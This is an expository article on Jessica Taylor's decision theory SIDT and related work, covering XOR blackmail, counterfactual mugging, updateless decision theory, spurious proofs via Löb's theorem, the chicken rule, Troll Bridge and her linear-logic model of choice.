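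SIDT needs neither of these, only a belief that connects the agent's action to something else, whatever the source of the connection. This is also why the agent pays in XOR blackmail. It connects paying with a termite-free house just as firmly as it connects taking one box with a full box. An early argument of Yudkowsky's distinguishes the two cases. If an agent could bind itself before the predictor acted, binding itself to take one box would help to fill the box, but binding itself to pay the blackmailer would not affect whether the house had termites.

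A defender of the computational view also argues that it makes the consequences of an action easier to define. An AI that knows its own source code S can define "the consequences of my doing X" as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". It is harder to see how to define them for a physical object, since even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself as a physical system. The defender admits that this leaves open how the theory applies to humans, who don't know their own source code.

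Critics have recently questioned whether the usual examples support the computational view. Many people feel that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but someone who takes an agent to be a physical object can reach the same verdict through EDT. Taylor's SIDT agent also cooperates with its twin without being an algorithm. The critics also suspect that algorithms are just abstractions that people use to describe physical processes. One defender replied that an infinite universe would contain exact physical duplicates of everyone, but a critic answered that a copy of a person is not that person.

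Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true or false. This would be enough to calculate the losses of $10,990 and $10,000 in XOR blackmail. That calculation depends on the agent considering its response to the letter without taking the letter's arrival as given, which it can do whether or not it is a computation.

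He also gives a case in which FDT's wider supposition seems to do harm. Someone who would be miserable as a parent is deciding whether to have children, and has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, they might never have been born. They would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Under SIDT, the person already knows that they exist, so remaining childless does not imply that they were never born, as long as the link with their father's choice is less than certain.

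### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Taylor could not express this problem directly in her terms. The predictor's accuracy connects what the agent does after heads with what the predictor does after tails. Only one of these happens, so no policy could show that the predictor was wrong. She therefore had the predictor make its prediction before the flip, without revealing it if the coin landed heads. The agent then believes:

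- If the coin lands heads, the prediction matches my choice.
- If it lands tails, I get $1,000,000 if the prediction was that I would pay, and otherwise nothing.
- If it lands heads, I lose $10 if I pay and nothing if I refuse.

After seeing heads, the agent compares −$10 with $0 and refuses.

Now suppose the agent has to choose before the flip. It believes the predictor will foresee its choice, so deciding to pay will bring $1,000,000 if the coin lands tails. If the agent gives the two sides equal weight, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10 = $499,995 and refusing is worth nothing, so it decides to pay. The decision rule itself does not include these equal weights, so they have to be added.

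The agent's later choice therefore conflicts with what it would have wanted earlier, which is called dynamic inconsistency. Taylor thought the conflict should be resolved, and suspected that the problem was assuming a single continuous life in which the agent makes an observation and takes an action at each step. Philosophers call the corresponding view of personal identity closed individualism. Her earlier essay mentioned the alternatives of empty individualism, on which a subject exists only for a moment, and open individualism, on which everyone is the same subject.

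She didn't develop the suggestion, and neither alternative would obviously help. If the agent at the moment of payment is a separate subject, it has even less reason to honour an earlier preference. If everyone is the same subject, there is still no $1,000,000 after the coin has landed heads. The agent would also need a reason to care about what would have happened after tails.

### Should the later choice match the earlier one?

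Updateless decision theory (UDT) was designed to remove this conflict. The agent follows the policy that looked best before it took any observations into account, so it pays after heads. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, treats dynamic inconsistency as a fundamental problem and compares it to setting an early alarm in the evening and hitting snooze in the morning.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this kind of choice with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent that follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. An agent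 that follows FDT pays, so it gets the lift.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to pay if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to take it without being bound, which saves the expense of binding. By Taylor's figures, her agent should be willing to give up almost $499,995 before the coin flip to bind itself to pay $10. In XOR blackmail, it should be willing to give up almost $990 before any letter arrives to bind itself to refuse.

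A UDT agent must judge its policies using a set of starting probabilities. It is unclear what these should be for a real agent, or which mathematical truths they should already include.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that the conflict is a fault. On this view, which draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's work, a person's earlier and later selves are different decision-makers with different evidence, and each should do what is best by its own evidence. Their choices may together lead to a loss, but neither self controls the whole sequence. The earlier self can bind the later one if it has the means, but an intention alone does not.

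DiGiovanni answers the argument from Parfit's case by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does, turns up in the city. The driver, who is harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her child is already safe. DiGiovanni holds that the traveller is in the same position. An updateless policy makes the most money only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what has happened. DiGiovanni accepts, though, that the earlier self might benefit from persuading itself to believe in UDT.

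This lets Taylor accept her agent's refusal after heads without changing her view of identity, but it helps her less with XOR blackmail. A CDT agent also decides by its present evidence when it reads the letter, and it refuses to pay. To defend paying, Taylor still has to explain why a sound house should count as a consequence of paying.

In 2025, Taylor discussed how people try to bind their later selves, for example with New Year's resolutions. She thought forcing oneself to keep ambitious commitments was usually unwise, partly because people making a resolution know little about the circumstances in which they will have to keep it. She preferred investments that make sense only if one later acts in a certain way, such as buying a home gym if one expects to use it.

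Taylor did not apply this to counterfactual mugging, where the earlier self's problem is not ignorance of what paying will be like. A deposit would solve the problem under SIDT, because an agent that would forfeit $11 for refusing after heads would rather pay the $10. But the forfeit is an artificial penalty, and Taylor advised against relying on such penalties for anything ambitious.

The table gives the theories' verdicts on these problems, with Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma for comparison. TDT's entries follow from Taylor's statement that SIDT agrees with TDT on the problems in her post. *Updateless Decision Theory* says that CDT and EDT refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. A dash means that none of these sources states a verdict.

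| Problem | SIDT | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Pay | Refuse | Pay | – | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | – | Refuse | Refuse | – | Pay |

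## Self-defeating proofs and Taylor's later revisions

Taylor later added a note to the end of her post, having realized that SIDT was very similar to proof-based UDT, a formal agent that searches for proofs about its own actions, and shared a flaw with it. Such an agent can prove that a good action would turn out badly, but the proof works only because the agent won't take that action. Researchers call the resulting statement a spurious counterfactual.

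### A proof that makes itself true

Vladimir Slepnev formalized proof-based UDT in 2011, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) recounts. The agent knows its own program and the program describing its surroundings. It works in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and looks for proofs of statements of the form "If I take action a, I get u". It then takes the action with the largest u. An SIDT agent does much the same with its beliefs.

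The "if" in these statements is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So a conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true, whatever payoff it mentions.

Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill has proved that it will take the $5 bill. It can then prove "If I take the $10 bill, I get nothing", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5 bill. Everything the agent proved is true, but it gets $5 less than it could have.

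Löb's theorem explains where the original proof could come from. By the theorem, PA can prove a statement S if it can prove "If S is provable, then S is true". PA therefore can't prove this implication for every statement, only for those it can prove anyway.

Let S be "If I take the $5 bill, I get 5, and if I take the $10 bill, I get 0". In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) described an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes the action it shows to be best. A malicious helper could search all proofs until it found one of S. If S is provable, the helper finds the proof, the agent takes the $5 bill, and S is true. PA can prove this conditional from the two programs alone, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and the helper finds the proof.

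The proof of the theorem uses a sentence G that refers to itself: "If G is provable, then S is true."

1. Suppose G is provable. PA can then also prove that G is provable, because it can check the proof line by line.
2. From G and the fact that G is provable, PA derives S.
3. If S is provable, the agent takes the $5 bill, so S is true.
4. So if G is provable, S is true. This is exactly what G states, so PA has now proved G.
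5. Since G is provable, step 2 supplies a proof of S.

The limit on how fast an agent can simulate its own computer doesn't prevent this kind of proof, because the argument doesn't involve running the program ahead of time. Taylor also can't just forbid her agent to reason about its computer. The agent cooperates with its twin only because it has beliefs about the rules both machines follow, and a proof like this one uses those same beliefs.

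### Playing chicken

Taylor's note also mentions the usual remedy, the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose PA proved S. PA also proves "If I take the $10 bill, I get 10" from the description of the problem. One action can't pay both 0 and 10, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, there is no proof of S, and the agent never has to act on the chicken rule.

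According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Benson-Tilsen showed that only this rule guarantees the best result for simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. A later argument extended this result to a wider class of agents. If an agent lacks the rule for some action, Löb's theorem can yield a proof that the agent doesn't take that action, and the agent will then miss any large reward for taking it.

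### A bridge that punishes the rule

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presented a problem, based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which this kind of agent still reasons badly. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the basic version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

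The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, a method that avoids the failure with the two bills. It nevertheless proves that crossing would destroy the bridge:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that PA proves "If I cross, I get −10".
2. The agent crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so PA is inconsistent.
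3. The troll punishes inconsistency, so the agent gets −10.
4. Therefore, if "If I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent stays put.

Staying put is defensible here because the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe, since a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski objected that the agent stays because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should be unsure what would happen.

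One commenter thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. If the player starts by assuming that only a lunatic would make the move, and so expects to play the rest of the game terribly, they may reject a good move just because they weren't going to make it.

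In a version with probabilities, the odd belief is clearly a mistake. The agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise maximizes expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. Demski also described a learning agent that might cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, until it discovers the proof and stops.

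He compared the problem to the smoking lesion, with inconsistency in place of the lesion. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because of what the action would reveal about the agent. He thought EDT and proof-based theories share this weakness because they evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows, as if it were an observation. Taylor's rule does this too, so SIDT resembles EDT in how it evaluates actions as well as in its verdicts on the standard problems.

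Demski pointed out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent can easily pass the test if it has a separate account of what each action would lead to. SIDT was meant to work without such an account.

### Why fixed code can't return something else

Taylor addressed the question of alternatives directly in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, where she imagined a robot that learns its source code is a program called A. The robot believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and gets X, but it still wants to say that it could have done Y.

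In the world where it does Y, A returns Y on those same observations. But anyone in that world could also calculate that A returns X. The world therefore contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Taylor concluded that reasoning about such a world breaks down before it gets very far.

A commenter replied that people routinely consider hypothetical situations without trouble by keeping them separate from their beliefs about what actually happened. That works for imagining that a broken vase hadn't broken. Taylor answered that the robot's case is different because the contradiction arises within the supposed world rather than from mixing that world with the real one.

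### No fact about the other action

Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there are facts about what the robot did and saw, but none about what would have happened if it had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider what would follow from each one and choose accordingly. She wrote that both SIDT and proof-based UDT basically take this approach.

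This classification weakens the position she began with. In critical agentialism, "If I take B, I will observe P" gets its meaning from a test the agent could carry out. Read as only a material conditional, the statement is true whenever the agent doesn't take B, even if the test would have failed. Spurious counterfactuals depend on this difference.

Taylor identified another problem, which she called "global accounting". The conditionals are useful only while the agent is unsure of its action. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the robot will do X. For that observer, "If the robot does Y, it gets a fortune" and "If the robot does Y, it gets nothing" are both true, so neither helps it judge whether X was a good choice. The robot is in the same position once it has acted.

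One commenter saw no serious relativism in this, reasoning that whoever knows more is more right. That rule is sensible for most disagreements, but here the observer's extra knowledge of what the robot will do makes the comparison empty, so the observer can say less about whether the robot should do it.

### A different policy, a different program

Taylor's other proposal, policy-dependent source code, keeps the counterfactual but changes the program. If the robot had done Y after seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy, so its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B when it looked. The proposal therefore doesn't require a world in which A returns Y.

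Supposing that the robot's code is B also means supposing a different past, in which its programmers wrote B and something led them to do so. Taylor accepted that the difference would ultimately be one of initial conditions, laws of physics, random events or the agent's location. She also had to give up the assumption that an agent's later actions can't affect its earlier observations, since what the robot sees when it inspects its code depends on what it would do afterwards.

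In return, the view makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A proof that A outputs X no longer shows anything about Y, because an agent that did Y would not be running A. The view also leads naturally to UDT, and so avoids SIDT's dynamic inconsistency in counterfactual mugging.

It remains unclear which program B is, since many programs do Y at the crucial moment and may differ in everything else. One commenter proposed a copy of A with one exception added, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to apply her idea. She also agreed with a critic that the choice of program is underdetermined, though she thought it wouldn't matter in most decision problems.

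### Demski's objections

Demski had also been moving away from nonrealism, but he thought the material conditional was a poor way to express it. His objection relied on *The Happy Dance Problem*, in which an agent has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do an embarrassing dance, which it would pay $100 to avoid. It expects to dance if it gets the money, assigning a 40% probability to getting the money and dancing, and 10% to getting the money and not dancing.

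Now suppose the agent chooses a plan beforehand by treating a material conditional as evidence. "If I get the money, I dance" rules out only the 10% case, while "If I get the money, I don't dance" rules out the 40% case. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

| Plan | Chance of money, given the conditional | Expected value | Expected value if the chance stays at 50% |
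|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 44.4% | $400 | $450 |
| Don't dance | 16.7% | $166.67 | $500 |

The agent plans to dance because refusing seems to make the money less likely. But in the problem, only the agent's expectations about itself connect the plan with the money.

Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance has already received the money and should take that into account. The agent then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski accepted that this avoids the problem, but still thought it showed that the conditional was the wrong thing to reason from. Taylor's reply protects an agent that decides at the last moment, but not one that plans ahead, as her agent did when it chose before the coin flip in counterfactual mugging. There she avoided the difficulty by fixing the weights of heads and tails separately.

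Demski preferred conditional probabilities, which are usually defined as the probability of both things happening divided by the probability of the condition. He thought that, defined this way, they behaved too much like material conditionals to escape the troll. He suggested treating conditional probability as basic instead, and claimed that an agent similar to EDT could then handle both the two bills and the bridge.

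Taylor conceded that the bridge is a problem for agents that play chicken, and that nonrealism probably requires agents to do so. She said that whether it is also a problem for policy-dependent source code depends on how the agent picks the alternative program. A special instruction to cross, added to the program, is the kind of "dumb reason" for crossing that a troll could punish.

Demski's most worrying problem for policy-dependent source code involves an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left has always yielded 10, and right yields 5. To consider going right, the agent must imagine being a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such a program might exist mainly in worlds very unlike the real one, where right is likely to yield 100. The agent would then go right because of the payoff in those worlds.

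Demski made the danger more specific by imagining programs with built-in exceptions. One of them goes right whenever it has played at least ten turns and gone right on no more than a tenth of them. If a good share of the worlds containing such programs pay unusually well, the agent may go right every time its record approaches 90% left. It would never settle on left, the better option, because staying left would seem to prove that it wasn't one of the programs in the well-paying worlds. Demski admitted that he was reasoning loosely about how such an agent would think.

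Taylor answered that the rival approach, logical counterfactuals, requires a stranger assumption. The agent must suppose that a program built to get the most reward goes right, even though going left obviously gives more. It is easier to suppose that the program has another goal, or doesn't maximize anything. But she agreed that these worlds could be "weird in a problematic way", and that her approach would have much in common with EDT. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange, though he still expected his example to defeat it. Taylor's reply shows that logical counterfactuals do no better, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to ignore the unusual worlds.

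### Choosing a bill in linear logic

Taylor next tried to make nonrealism more exact with linear logic, which the mathematician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Ordinary logic lets a reasoner use the same fact as often as needed. In linear logic, formulas behave like resources that a proof uses up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains. In Taylor's vending machine example, "$1 → CandyBar" means that a dollar can be exchanged for a candy bar, after which the dollar is gone.

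Her model of the two bills has these rules, where ⊗ means "together with":

- TakeFive : Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
- TakeTen : Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
- MachineFive : ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
- MachineTen : ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")

Start is the situation before the choice. Ret(M, "Five") means that M, the agent's program, returns "Five". The agent tries to prove that it can get from Start to End with as much money as possible, and uses the proof as its plan. Carrying out a plan that contains TakeTen means picking up the $10 bill.

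Either action uses up Start, so the agent can't take both bills or state both results as facts. In this sense there is no fact about what the other bill would have brought. But the proof rules allow a plan with TakeFive and a plan with TakeTen, and the agent can compare them before carrying one out. Taylor likens the logic to a territory and the proof system to a map that shows more routes than anyone will travel.

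The last two rules connect the choice to the program. The agent needs the token ITookFive or ITookTen before it can conclude what M returns, and it gets the token only by acting. The model therefore includes the belief that the agent's choice will match a fixed program, but the agent can't use that belief to find out its choice beforehand. Taylor pointed out that this would fail if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M, see the answer and do the opposite.

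Suppose the agent nevertheless becomes sure in advance that M returns "Five". It can plan to use TakeTen and then MachineTen, which gives Ret(M, "Ten") and contradicts that assurance. Anything follows from a contradiction, including a payoff of $1,000,000. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff therefore takes the $10 bill, which makes the assurance false. A foolish agent would notice that the contradiction also implies the worst possible payoff, avoid the $10 bill and make the assurance true.

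The safeguard resembles the chicken rule, since the agent does what it was sure it wouldn't do, and Taylor described it as essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution. The safeguard also relies on TakeTen, which guarantees $10 from the start. In Troll Bridge, the agent has no such guarantee for crossing, and maximizing the provable payoff didn't solve the problem.

### What the model adds

One commenter didn't see what linear logic contributed, because researchers already knew how to remove the spurious proofs. Taylor listed three advantages over modal UDT, a version of proof-based UDT stated in the logic of provability:

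- It doesn't require an infinite search for proofs.
- It handles problems with several steps more elegantly.
- It works when the agent doesn't know its source code, although the agent then can't take account of connections that depend on that code.

She also thought her model was better motivated than modal UDT. Modal UDT searches for material conditionals with no explanation of why they are the right thing to search for, whereas each rule in her model describes something the agent can do or will learn by doing it.

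In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, another critic argued that spurious counterfactuals arise only because people use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. The critic added that almost any other system would avoid them, so avoiding them is little evidence in a system's favour. Taylor replied that avoiding them had never been the main purpose, and that she had covered the problem only in an appendix. She wanted a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that those choices match the output of a particular machine.

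The model achieves that, but it takes the payoff of each bill as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent would learn what its actions lead to. The critic also doubted that such an agent believes in free will. It may only model its situation as if it had a choice, much as someone may round figures to whole numbers without believing they are whole.

### How Taylor's view changed

Taylor held the nonrealist view when she proposed SIDT in 2020. By early April that year, she preferred policy-dependent source code, mainly because she thought it might solve the problem of global accounting and the conflict between earlier and later choices, though she still described the approach as unfinished.

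Later in 2020, the linear logic model moved Taylor partway back toward nonrealism. She was less worried about global accounting than before, and more worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes, while nonrealism needs only one. She said she was still not confident.

When a reader later asked Taylor whether she still endorsed the linear logic post, she said she did, and added that policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had once thought. She still recommended her original essay on critical agentialism as the general framework that had led to the linear logic model, but called it "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places".
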